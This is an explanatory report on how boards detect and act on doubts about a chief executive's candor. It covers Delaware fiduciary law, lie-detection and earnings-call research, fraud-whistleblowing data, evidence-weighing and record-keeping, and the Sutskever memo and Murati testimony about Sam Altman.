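# How organizations detect and act on concerns about a leader's candor

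## What a chief executive owes the board

A board of directors has final legal authority over a company or a nonprofit organization. It appoints a chief executive to run the organization day to day, and then governs largely on what that person tells it. Candor here means telling the board truthfully, without being asked, what it needs to know to do its job. If directors doubt a chief executive's candor, they also have reason to doubt whatever they based on that person's word, from last year's budget to the figures they gave shareholders. Lawyers, auditors and directors have developed a process for handling such doubts, much of it after corporate scandals. It starts when someone notices a possible falsehood and can end with a vote on whether the chief executive stays.

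### What a board does and how little it sees

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so the state's statute and its specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, set the rules for a good share of American boards. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board may manage the company's business itself or have others manage it "under the direction of" the board. In a large company, executives manage the business, while the directors approve strategy, budgets and big deals, oversee risk and legal compliance, and choose the chief executive.

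Shareholders elect the directors. A large company typically has about ten, and the chief executive nearly always holds one of the seats, sometimes as chair. Most of the others are independent, meaning they are not executives and have no close tie to the company or its chief executive. Committees do much of the detailed work. Delaware law lets a board delegate almost all of its authority to them, according to a casebook on the open-textbook site H2O. The audit committee, made up of independent directors, oversees the accounts, the auditors and complaints about either. Another committee usually sets executives' pay. When some directors have a conflict of interest, the board can also create a temporary special committee with power to handle that matter without them.

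The board hires a chief executive by vote, usually after a committee has run a search, and agrees a contract that sets pay and the terms of departure. It can also remove the chief executive without a shareholder vote, normally by a simple majority of directors. Removal can still be difficult because the contract may promise a large payment on departure, and a chief executive who controls enough shares can respond by replacing the directors.

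Despite their authority, directors see very little firsthand. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster's Court of Chancery ruling on what executives must report, quotes an estimate that boards meet roughly six to ten times a year, while senior executives work in the business continuously. The chief executive commonly settles the agenda with the chair, approves the board papers and chooses which colleagues present. The board therefore judges the chief executive mostly on evidence that the chief executive has selected or approved.

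Delaware law accepts this dependence up to a point. A statute protects directors who rely in good faith on an executive's report that turns out to be wrong. The courts also do not fault a board for assuming that employees are honest, "absent grounds to suspect deception", a phrase Laster took from an earlier case. Directors who have such grounds can no longer count on that assumption to protect them.

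### Four failures of candor, and what resembles them

A chief executive can fail in candor in at least four ways. The examples here are invented.

- A false statement: the chief executive tells the board that the largest customer has renewed its contract, knowing that the customer has refused.
- An omission: the chief executive recommends buying a supplier and does not mention that a sibling owns a third of it.
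- Conflicting accounts given to different people: the chief executive tells the finance chief that the board demanded the job cuts, and tells the board that the finance chief proposed them.
- A false claim that someone else has approved something: the chief executive tells the product team that the lawyers have cleared a launch, when the lawyers have never heard of it.

Someone listening only for false statements of fact about the business can easily miss a chief executive giving people conflicting accounts or falsely claiming that something was approved. Each person may find nothing odd in the account they hear, and the contradiction comes to light only when two of them compare what they were told. A false claim of approval disables a safeguard, because colleagues who would have insisted on a review think that someone has already done it.

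An honest mistake can look much like deception from the outside. Suppose the head of sales tells the chief executive in the morning that a customer has renewed, and the chief executive repeats this to the board. If the customer has not renewed, the statement is wrong, but it is a mistake rather than a lie because the chief executive believed it at the time. The mistake becomes an omission if the chief executive later learns the truth and does not correct the board.

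Optimism is harder to judge, since boards often hire people for it. A chief executive who forecasts, "We will ship in June," can be honest and still be wrong. But if the engineers have told the chief executive to expect October, the board needs their estimate too, even if the chief executive sincerely hopes to ship in June.

A chief executive may properly keep some facts from the board. The *Restatement of Agency*, a standard summary of American law on people who act for others, requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal (the person or body the agent acts for) would wish to have. The text, which the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted in the McDonald's case, makes an exception where passing them on would break "a superior duty owed by the agent to another person". For example, a chief executive might hold a supplier's trade secret under a confidentiality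 agreement, or know the medical reason for a colleague's leave. The exception allows the chief executive to withhold such a fact, but not to give the board a false account in its place. The chief executive can usually tell the board that some constraint exists and let it take legal advice.

### The duty in Delaware law

Directors and executives are fiduciaries, which means the law holds them to a high standard because they look after something on behalf of others. According to the State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way*, directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty means putting the company's interest ahead of one's own, and care means becoming properly informed before deciding. Courts defer to the business decisions of directors who meet both duties, under a presumption called the business judgment rule.

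The Delaware Supreme Court did not expressly say whether officers, the executives a board appoints, owe the same fiduciary duties as directors until *Gantler v. Stephens* in 2009, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of the decision. First Niles Financial, a small bank holding company, had put itself up for sale in 2004. One bidder withdrew after William Stephens, the chairman and chief executive, allegedly refused to hand over material it had requested, according to Law360 (2009). A case brief by Caddell, *Gantler v. Stephens*, adds that Stephens did not keep the rest of the board informed about the sale. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claims, but the Supreme Court reinstated them and held that "the fiduciary duties of officers are the same as those of directors".

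A commentator at the law firm Allen Matkins objects to equating officers' duties with directors' duties. The commentator argues that officers are agents of the corporation and directors are not, so officers' duties come from agency law, and cites the law professor Deborah DeMott in support. This view does not relax a chief executive's duty of candor, because agents have a specific obligation to keep the principal informed, which is more concrete than the general duties of loyalty and care.

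In *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court considered how much a chief executive must volunteer to the board. The board of Towers Watson, a consulting company, had let its chairman and chief executive, John Haley, negotiate a merger with Willis Group. The directors knew that he was in line to run the combined company, which would be twice the size of the old one, and that his pay would probably rise, according to *Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (2020), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Shareholders alleged that he had received a detailed pay proposal during the negotiations and had not told the board. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. A majority of the Supreme Court revived it, finding that the conflict would have been material to the board, according to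 *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged* (Sherry, 2020). One justice dissented, reasoning that the directors already expected a raise and the details added nothing important.

"Material" is the legal word for important enough to disclose. Under the test in *Haley*, a fact was material if a reasonable director would have regarded it as significant in evaluating the deal, even if disclosing it would not have changed the vote. Agency law uses a similar test of whether the fact might affect the principal's decisions.

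The split in *Haley* matters to any chief executive who assumes the board more or less knows already. The majority's view seems more realistic. A director who expects the negotiator to get a raise would still want to know about a pay proposal during the bargaining, when the board could sit in on the talks or send someone else. The ruling came before any trial, so the shareholders still had to prove their account.

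*Haley* concerned an executive's own interests, and the McDonald's ruling of January 2023 extended the duty to problems elsewhere in the company. The defendant was the former head of human resources (the company had separately investigated its chief executive), and shareholders accused him of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The complaint described coordinated filings with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and a walkout in 30 cities, followed by a second round of filings and a second one-day strike in 10 cities. The defendant argued that only directors, not officers, owe a duty of oversight.

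Laster disagreed, reasoning that a board cannot oversee a company without information and that officers are placed to supply it. He also reasoned that under *Gantler*, officers owe the same duties as directors, that agents must inform their principals, and that a board must be able to hold its executives to account. Officers must therefore try in good faith to set up systems that bring them the information they need. When they see a red flag, meaning a warning sign that a more senior officer or the board would want to know about, they must deal with it or report it upward. The chief executive is likely to be responsible for the whole company. Most other officers answer only for their own areas, but they must also report a grave enough warning from elsewhere.

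Laster acknowledged that this was new law. In a paper for the Washington Legal Foundation (2023), the law professor Stephen Bainbridge called it an "arguably unprecedented jump" and complained that the judge had rewritten the plaintiffs' case. On March 1, 2023, Laster dismissed the shareholders' claims against McDonald's directors (Goodwin 2023). He then dismissed the claim against the human resources chief in an *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, under the rule that shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must first ask the board to bring the suit or show that asking would be futile.

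The principle has survived. In September 2025 the same court let a claim proceed against the chief executive and the chief science officer of Teligent, a failed maker of generic drugs. The chancellor found it "reasonably conceivable" that the two had not told the board about known problems with the Food and Drug Administration, according to Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al*. Both had asked the court to dismiss the claim, and a ruling at that stage decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach. The case was still ongoing in August 2026, when a letter from the Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) recorded that Teligent's board had never set up a compliance reporting system, even after it learned of possible violations.

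Winning money from an executive on this theory is difficult because the plaintiff has to prove bad faith, for instance that the executive consciously ignored a red flag. Carelessness is not enough. A board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer believes without proving a breach of duty, though the contract may make that expensive. Directors can easily confuse the two standards and wait for courtroom proof before they protect themselves.

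### When the organization has no shareholders

A nonprofit corporation has no owners, and its board serves a mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about the duties of nonprofit directors at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and began as a nonprofit. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, he said that directors owe a nonprofit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They oversee the staff but do not manage them. Choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among their most important tasks, and they may properly dismiss a chief executive they find is not advancing the mission.

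Schizer was a paid witness for Musk, at $1,500 an hour, and he was describing customary practice, which is looser than a court's statement of the law. But his general description is conventional, and the defense cross-examined him mainly about his ignorance of AI technology and how much money OpenAI's nonprofit now had.

A nonprofit's purpose also affects which facts are important enough to disclose. In a business, a fact usually matters to the board because it affects money or legal exposure. A nonprofit's directors need to know whatever affects the mission, even when no money is at stake. In a case that Altman and OpenAI were contesting, Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board whose mission includes safety could not accept such conduct even if the model proved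 harmless. He gave the same answer about a chief executive who fails to give the board complete and reliable information.

Fewer people can correct a nonprofit board than a company's board. Shareholders who think a company's directors have been fooled can sue or elect new directors. Many nonprofit boards choose their own successors, and outside enforcement falls mostly to a state attorney general, who has thousands of other charities to watch. Natasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified at the same trial that she had thought OpenAI's structure was well designed to resist pressure from investors. Such a structure still depends on the organization's leaders keeping the board informed.

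### The chain, and where one person can block it

Staff normally report trouble to their managers, managers to the executives, the chief executive to the board, and the board to regulators, owners and the public. People shorten the report at each step, and mostly they should, since directors don't want to read every engineering complaint. At most steps there is also more than one route for the information. For example, an employee can try a second manager, and a regulator can question several directors.

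The chief executive alone can keep information from reaching the board, because they decide what goes into its papers and have great influence over the pay and careers of colleagues who could contradict them. If the board receives false information, directors repeat it in good faith, and in the board's name, to shareholders and officials who are even less able to check it.

Information can bypass the chief executive in several ways. The outside auditors report to the audit committee. Federal sentencing guidelines reward companies for having a working compliance program and call for the people who run it to have direct access to the board or one of its committees. Many companies have a hotline, often anonymous and run by an outside firm, for reporting suspected wrongdoing. Some state AI laws protect staff who go to the authorities.

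Senior executives can also have a duty to use these routes. In a 2009 case about the insurer AIG, which Laster discussed in the McDonald's ruling, the court inferred from the shareholders' allegations that two senior officers knew of misconduct they should have reported to the independent directors, including the audit committee. The chief executive was a defendant in the same case, so reporting to him would have been no use. These routes also fail if reports go first to the chief executive's office.

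## Noticing that a leader's account may be false

These routes help only once someone suspects a falsehood. A director may find an answer too smooth, or an engineer may read in a board paper that the tests went well and remember them differently. The engineer has a much better reason for doubt. Experiments on lie detection suggest that impressions like the director's are very unreliable, while studies of corporate fraud suggest that insiders like the engineer are often the people who expose it.

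### Demeanor

Psychologists usually study lie detection by asking people to judge recordings of volunteers, mostly college students, who either lie or tell the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of such studies, with 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, partly because they tended to believe what they heard.

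The judges suspected 47% of the lies but also 39% of the truths, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to suspect a false statement as a true one. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, a 2011 analysis of similar research, found that liars and truth tellers behave almost identically, so even an attentive observer has little to notice.

Watching someone's face does not seem to help people detect lies. Judges who saw video without sound were right about 50.5% of the time, and in direct comparisons they did worse than people who read a transcript. Judges who only heard the speaker did about as well as those who could also see them, so a director who joins a board meeting by phone is probably not much worse at detecting a lie than one who can see the speaker.

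Most people who lie in laboratory studies face no consequences if they are disbelieved, whereas a chief executive has far more to lose. The closest evidence comes from studies that gave speakers some reason to want to be believed. In experiments that varied this motivation directly, lies were slightly easier to tell from truths when speakers were motivated. Across the whole body of research, that difference disappeared, and motivated speakers just looked less honest. Bond and DePaulo suspect that people who fear being disbelieved look the way people expect liars to look, whether or not they are lying. If so, a board that relies on demeanor in a tense meeting may mistake an honest executive's nervousness for lying. The effect of high stakes remains uncertain, though, because a student who wants to do well in an experiment has much less at stake than an executive who wants to keep a job.

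Boardrooms also differ from laboratories in that chief executives prepare what they will say and directors already know them. In experiments, prepared lies were somewhat harder to detect. Judges who had already seen a speaker were right 56% of the time, against 52% for judges who had not, but people were also more inclined to believe a familiar speaker.

Directors who believe they read people unusually well may be mistaken. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a study in which Bond and DePaulo examined how well individuals judge whether someone is lying. The best judges were right about 75% of the time, a score no higher than luck would have produced among so many people. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

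Training people to detect deception helps a little. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies and found that training improved performance by about a third of a standard deviation, conventionally a small to medium effect. Trained people caught more lies but were hardly any better at recognizing truths. Courses that taught people to examine the content of a statement worked better than courses on body language.

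### The language of earnings calls

Executives' words might be a better guide than their manner to whether their account is true. Researchers can test this on earnings calls, where a company's leaders discuss its quarterly results with financial analysts. Thousands of transcripts exist, and some companies later restate, or formally correct, the results discussed on those calls.

Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, collected 29,663 transcripts of US companies' calls from September 2003 to May 2007. They labeled a call deceptive if the company later restated that quarter's results and the restatement looked serious. They used four definitions of serious, the strictest of which required a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforcement release alleging fraud or a material misstatement. They counted words in categories that earlier research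 had linked to lying, fitted a statistical model to some of the calls and tested it on the rest.

Given one deceptive and one truthful call, the model gave the deceptive one the higher score 56% to 67% of the time, depending on the definition of deception and on whose words it used. A random guess would be right 50% of the time. Chief executives on the deceptive calls used more phrases like "you know" and "everybody knows", more extremely positive words and fewer words expressing anxiety.

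This signal is real but weak for judging any particular person. When Larcker and Zakolyukina flagged the highest-scoring tenth of chief executives' calls, they caught about a quarter of the SEC cases. Those cases made up 1.6% of all the calls and only 3.9% of the flagged ones. The labels also depend on the assumption that the executives knew the accounts were wrong.

Later researchers turned to machine learning. *The Tangled Webs We Weave* (2024) scored chief executives by how closely their language resembled that of known serious offenders. One of the researchers put the model's accuracy at 85%, against about 65% for earlier methods, according to the Strategic Management Society's *A New Study Uses Machine Learning to Predict CEO Deception*. Because deception is rare, a model with that accuracy could still be wrong about most of the calls it flags. If it were right about 85% of deceptive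 calls and 85% of honest ones, and 1.6% of calls were deceptive, only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

The study's findings about how analysts responded may matter more to a board. Analysts tended to give better recommendations to chief executives the model scored as deceptive, and the most highly rated analysts were especially likely to. The advantage in recommendations was smaller for habitual deceivers, so analysts may learn from repeated exposure.

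Other researchers have analyzed the sound of the speaker's voice as well as the words. Lu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Can earnings conference calls tell more lies?*, used both and detected fraud cases 8.64% better than the best earlier model they tried. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lie to me*, studied 1,039 calls, 212 of which preceded a notice that the company would file its accounts late. Their model, which also used both sound and text, ranked a late filer above another company about 89% of the time, compared with 55% for a checklist of evasive answers applied to the text alone.

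A company can file late without lying, though, and a troubled company's calls may sound different for reasons other than evasion. Chen and Zhang checked whether the length of the call could explain their result, but not whether the company's size or finances could.

*Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) matched 109 calls that came before restatements with 218 calls from similar companies that had no recorded restatement. A model using the calls' text ranked the pre-restatement call above a comparison call 63% of the time. A model using only public facts, such as the company's size, losses and any late filings, did so 65% of the time. Adding the text to those facts produced no detectable gain, although the sample was too small to rule out a useful one. The text model also scored the restating companies' calls from two or three years earlier about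 as high as their last calls before the restatement, so it may have learned to recognize a type of company rather than anything an executive was hiding.

Efe and colleagues also gave a large language model the transcripts with the names removed. It did slightly better, at 67%, but it could name the exact company in 66% of the transcripts. The model was released after the restatements, so its training data may have included them. A board that asks a chatbot whether a well-known chief executive sounds truthful faces the same problem, because the answer may reflect the executive's reputation.

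### Who uncovers fraud

Researchers can also trace who brought past frauds to light. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the press 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The cases settled without a court verdict, so some may have involved gross negligence or mistakes rather than fraud.

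Dyck and colleagues credited whoever began exposing the fraud. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower. They would also have credited the press if an employee had secretly tipped off a reporter, so the 17% credited to employees may be too low.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" explains the pattern partly by how hard it is to find evidence. An employee may come across it during ordinary work, while an SEC lawyer has to go looking for it. Financial incentives matter too. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that speaking up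 led to being fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

The share of fraud cases uncovered by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. Dyck and colleagues link the increase to a new auditing standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud.

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 more recent investigations from 143 countries and territories, which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected from its members. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and internal audit, the next most common source, uncovered 15%. Employees provided 55% of the tips. The median loss was $475,000 when an owner or executive was responsible and $50,000 when an ordinary employee was.

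The two sets of figures are hard to compare because ACFE counts frauds against organizations of every size, and most of its cases involve theft. Only 6% involved false financial statements. Both sets also leave out undiscovered fraud. A chief executive who falsely tells colleagues that the lawyers have cleared a launch may take no money, and would probably appear in neither set. Still, both sets suggest that people who see the work firsthand are an important source of information.

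ACFE also reports that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioral warning sign, such as refusing to take vacations or having a "wheeler-dealer" attitude. To use such a sign, a director would need to know how many honest executives show it too. Investigators who already know who was guilty may also easily remember something odd about that person.

### How far the evidence should move an observer

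Evidence counts against a statement to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the statement is false than if it is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, turns this into simple arithmetic on odds. For example, a chief executive might tell the board that the largest customer has renewed its contract. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, except for how strongly an impression that someone is lying counts as evidence, which comes from Bond and DePaulo's averages.

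Suppose a director thinks there is a 5% chance that a chief executive's statement is false, which is odds of 1 to 19. If the director then gets the impression that the chief executive is lying, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2, and the chance rises to about 6%.

Suppose that, instead of this impression, the director has an email in which the customer's purchasing manager asks how to close the account. The manager might send this email even if the customer had renewed, perhaps because the news had not reached them, but suppose it is ten times as likely if the customer has not renewed. The odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%. A second document of the same strength, such as a billing record showing no payments due next year, raises the odds to 100 to 19, or about 84%. This calculation holds only if the documents are independent, meaning that an innocent explanation for one would not also explain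 the other.

The table shows that the starting figure makes a large difference. The second column gives the effect of an impression alone, and the last two columns leave the impression out.

| Starting chance that the statement is false | After an impression of lying | After one document | After two independent documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 6% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 23% | 71% | 96% |

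When people judge whether a statement is a lie, they seem to neglect how likely a lie was in the first place. In an experiment reported in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, participants whose suspicions followed the statistical likelihood of a lie were better at spotting lies. The initial estimate of that likelihood should be low for most statements by most executives. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims and people who narrowly avoided becoming victims, cites research showing that most people tell the truth most of the time. The estimate should be higher if the same chief executive has already given the board a false account of a similar matter.

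Repeated reports are easy to mistake for independent evidence. Suppose the director's first evidence had been a colleague's report that the customer was leaving, and that this report was also ten times as likely if the leader's account of the renewal was false. The director would again put the probability that the account was false at about 34%. If the colleague repeats the report a week later, that figure should hardly change, since someone who misunderstood the first time will probably repeat the misunderstanding. It should also hardly change if three other people give the same report but heard it from that colleague. Ilya Sutskever, then a director of OpenAI, relied heavily on one informant when he set out his concerns about Sam Altman in 2023, so the number of incidents he listed could not by itself show how strong his case was.

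An unsuccessful search is also evidence. Suppose a search has a 50% chance of finding a cancellation email if the customer has not renewed, and a 5% chance if it has. A director who initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the customer has not renewed should lower that to about 3% after searching properly and finding nothing. Anyone who counts only the searches that find something will end up too suspicious, because with enough emails to search, almost any executive will appear to have contradicted themselves somewhere.

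These figures also concern only whether the statement is false. The chief executive may have believed it, and evidence about what they believed has to come from another source, such as a message in which someone told them before the meeting that the customer had refused.

### Checking a doubtful statement

The four kinds of failure described earlier call for different checks. Those below follow from the reasoning about independent evidence, and a director or senior colleague can make most of them without accusing anyone.

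People can find conflicting accounts by comparing what each of them heard. In the invented case of the job cuts, a director and the finance chief would learn from one conversation that each had been told the other wanted the cuts. Each should describe what they remember before hearing the other's version, because hearing it first may lead them to unconsciously adjust their own. But the conversation may never happen, since directors are often reluctant to voice doubts even to one another.

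When the chief executive says that someone has approved something, the obvious check is to ask that person. The question should be open, because a lawyer who once glanced at an early draft may quickly say yes to "Did you clear the launch?" Asking "What did you review, when, and what did you conclude?" makes a careless, misleading answer less likely. The lawyer may also have approved a narrower version, in which case the chief executive exaggerated or misunderstood the approval rather than inventing it.

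A claim about a contract, a test result or a date can usually be checked against a record. The best records were made before the dispute began and for an unrelated purpose, so a signed contract or an automatic system log is stronger evidence than a summary the chief executive's office wrote for the board. The checker should decide beforehand which record would settle the matter and where it ought to be, because that makes an inconvenient result harder to explain away, whether it supports the leader's account or contradicts it.

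Omissions are the hardest to find because there is no statement to check. A director can ask whether the board should know anything else about a deal, including any personal interest in it. If the chief executive then leaves out a sibling's ownership of the supplier, someone can later check that answer against a share register. Often, though, the board will learn of an omission only if an employee or an outsider reports it, for example through a hotline.

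Before drawing a conclusion, the checker should normally ask the chief executive to explain the discrepancy. The customer may have renewed by phone that morning, with the paperwork still to come. But if asking might lead someone to destroy records or punish a witness, the checker should secure the evidence first.

Finally, a director should keep a log of the chief executive's corrections. A chief executive who calls the next day to correct a wrong figure is doing what candor requires. A correction that comes only after a director has found a contract that shows the error is less reassuring, and a run of such corrections is more informative than any single one. Each entry should record the date, the original statement, the question that prompted the correction and the chief executive's explanation. The log should also include corrections the chief executive volunteered and statements that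 proved accurate when checked, because six late corrections among ten checked statements are much more worrying than six among five hundred.

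## Recording the evidence

A log of corrections mainly helps the director who keeps it. Once a concern goes to other directors or to a lawyer, people who were not there need to be able to test it, perhaps years later. Memory alone is a poor basis for that. In 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former White House counsel, testified to the Senate from memory, confidently and at length, about their conversations on the Watergate burglary. *John Dean's Memory* (Ulric Neisser, 1981) compares his account of two of those conversations with Nixon's secret tapes. Dean had much of the wording wrong, and sometimes the gist of a particular meeting, although he was right that Nixon had taken part in a cover-up. An employee who makes similar mistakes about a chief executive may be right overall and still lose the argument, because a single email can disprove a detail.

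### What an entry should contain

A usable entry includes the date, the speaker's exact words, and the names of the people who heard them. It also includes the document that contradicts the statement, or where to find it, and covers whether the source is firsthand, who else could confirm the account, and any possible innocent explanation.

Suppose a director doubts the chief executive's claim, in the earlier invented example, that the largest customer has renewed its contract. A poor entry might read: "The CEO lied about the renewal again. Everyone in sales knows the customer is leaving." Nobody can check this. "Lied" is a conclusion about what the chief executive knew, "again" refers to incidents the director has not listed, and "everyone in sales" may turn out to be one person. A better entry takes about five minutes longer to write:

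| Part of the entry | What the director writes |
|---|---|
| Date | Board meeting, Tuesday, March 4, about 10:40 a.m. Written at 6 p.m. the same day. |
| Exact words | "They've renewed for two years." Sure of "renewed", less sure of "two years". |
| Who heard them | Five directors, and the company secretary, who took the minutes. |
| Contradicting document | Email of March 3 in which the customer's purchasing manager asks how to close the account. It is in the customer's file in the sales system. |
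| Source | Firsthand for the statement and the email. Secondhand for the claim that the chief executive had seen the email, which came from the head of sales. |
| Who could confirm | The account manager who received the email, and the purchasing manager. |
| Innocent explanation | The customer may have renewed by phone after sending the email, or the chief executive may have relied on an older sales report. |

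The row on the source matters most here because it shows that the director has good evidence that the statement was wrong but only a secondhand report that the chief executive knew. Anyone who reads the entry can see that the next step is to ask the account manager whether and when the email went to the chief executive.

A director who learns something later should add a dated note and leave the original text alone, because a clumsy entry written the same day is better evidence than one that someone has revised without saying so.

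### The Sutskever memo

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was its chief scientist and a director, wrote the best-known record of this kind. In the fall of 2023 he sent a 52-page memo about Sam Altman, the chief executive, to the three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. He testified about it on October 1, 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit.

Sutskever had already discussed his concerns with the three directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He compiled a document, and on its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought the board should dismiss Altman. He said he had been "pretty careful" with the contents and wanted to build a picture from "a large number of small pieces of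 evidence". Most or perhaps all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They included messages between Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

Sutskever feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear", so he did not send Altman the memo. He sent it to the directors through an expiring link because he was worried about leaks. When asked what he feared would happen if it leaked, he described his worry as "a generalized concern".

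Keeping the memo from Altman was defensible while the evidence still needed securing. But it meant the directors received 52 pages of accusations without Altman's explanation of any of them, which made it more important for someone else to look for innocent explanations.

Sutskever mostly had not done that. In one section, he wrote that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out as its president for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, has publicly denied that the firm fired Altman and says it asked him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

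The other sections had similar gaps. Sutskever had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Murati and Altman, according to the memo. As far as he knew, he had also not spoken to Peter Welinder, whom he had listed as a witness. He had not checked with Brockman whether a claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer was true. When asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had fully believed what Murati told him.

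Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain people, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. That is good practice, but he did not know whether anyone had followed the suggestions and had not discussed them with the other directors.

Some entries also described something other than dishonesty. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting conditions set by Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher, who wanted to run all of OpenAI's research. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright. Even if indecision is a serious failing in a chief executive, it is not evidence of lying, and including it under the same heading made the charge harder to assess. An entry on Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, was more relevant. Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever had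 heard one version himself, so only the version given to Pachocki needed confirming.

Even the memo's history is uncertain. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026) reported that Sutskever told the trial jury he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. In his deposition, he had said only that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and that "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not seemed feasible. The difference matters because a long search is likely to turn up some apparent contradictions even if the leader is candid.

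By the time of the deposition, Sutskever had changed his mind about his method, though he did not withdraw the accusations. He testified that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation". He also said that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had some reason to play down the memo. But his admissions were about whom he had and had not called, and those people could easily contradict him if he was wrong.

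### The GPT-4 Turbo entry

One section of the memo was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel. The DSB was the deployment safety board, on which OpenAI and Microsoft jointly reviewed models before release. Sutskever wrote that Altman had misreported to Murati the legal team's view on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed the board's review.

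Murati gave her account in a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said, "No." She testified that after speaking to Altman she had checked with Kwon, found that the two men's accounts differed, and had the safety board review the model anyway as a precaution.

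Murati's evidence is much better than what Sutskever had given the directors. She heard Altman's statement herself and then asked Kwon, whose view Altman was reporting. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him in 2025 whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, he did not know, nor did he know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, adding that at the time he had thought he knew.

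His entry combined several claims, and the evidence for each is different:

| Claim | Evidence in the public testimony | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that the legal team had decided no review was needed | Murati, who heard him | A message or note from that day; Altman's recollection |
| The legal team had not decided this | Murati's conversation with Kwon | Kwon's own account; any written legal advice |
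| Altman knew that his statement was wrong | An inference from the mismatch | What Kwon had told Altman, and when |
| GPT-4 Turbo went out without review | Murati testified that it was reviewed | The safety board's records |

Murati's testimony supports the first two claims but contradicts the last. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked his expert witness to assume that last claim. Even if the review took place, Altman's alleged misstatement would still matter, since the review would have happened only because Murati checked.

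The claim about Altman's knowledge is the hardest to prove. Kwon might have told Altman that the law did not require a review and told Murati that company policy did, and Altman might have repeated the first answer carelessly. The testimony contains no evidence of this, but an entry should list innocent explanations of this kind. One call to Kwon could probably have confirmed this one or ruled it out.

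In the answers reported from the trial, Altman defended his honesty in general rather than his account of this episode. Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He acknowledged he had heard that people he had done business with called him a liar. He testified that he typically tells the truth but has occasionally lied, the Daily Journal reported. His lawyers later filed a brief attacking Molo's questioning as unsubstantiated, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI's lawyer had challenged the entry more directly in Sutskever's deposition, by showing how little of it Sutskever knew firsthand.

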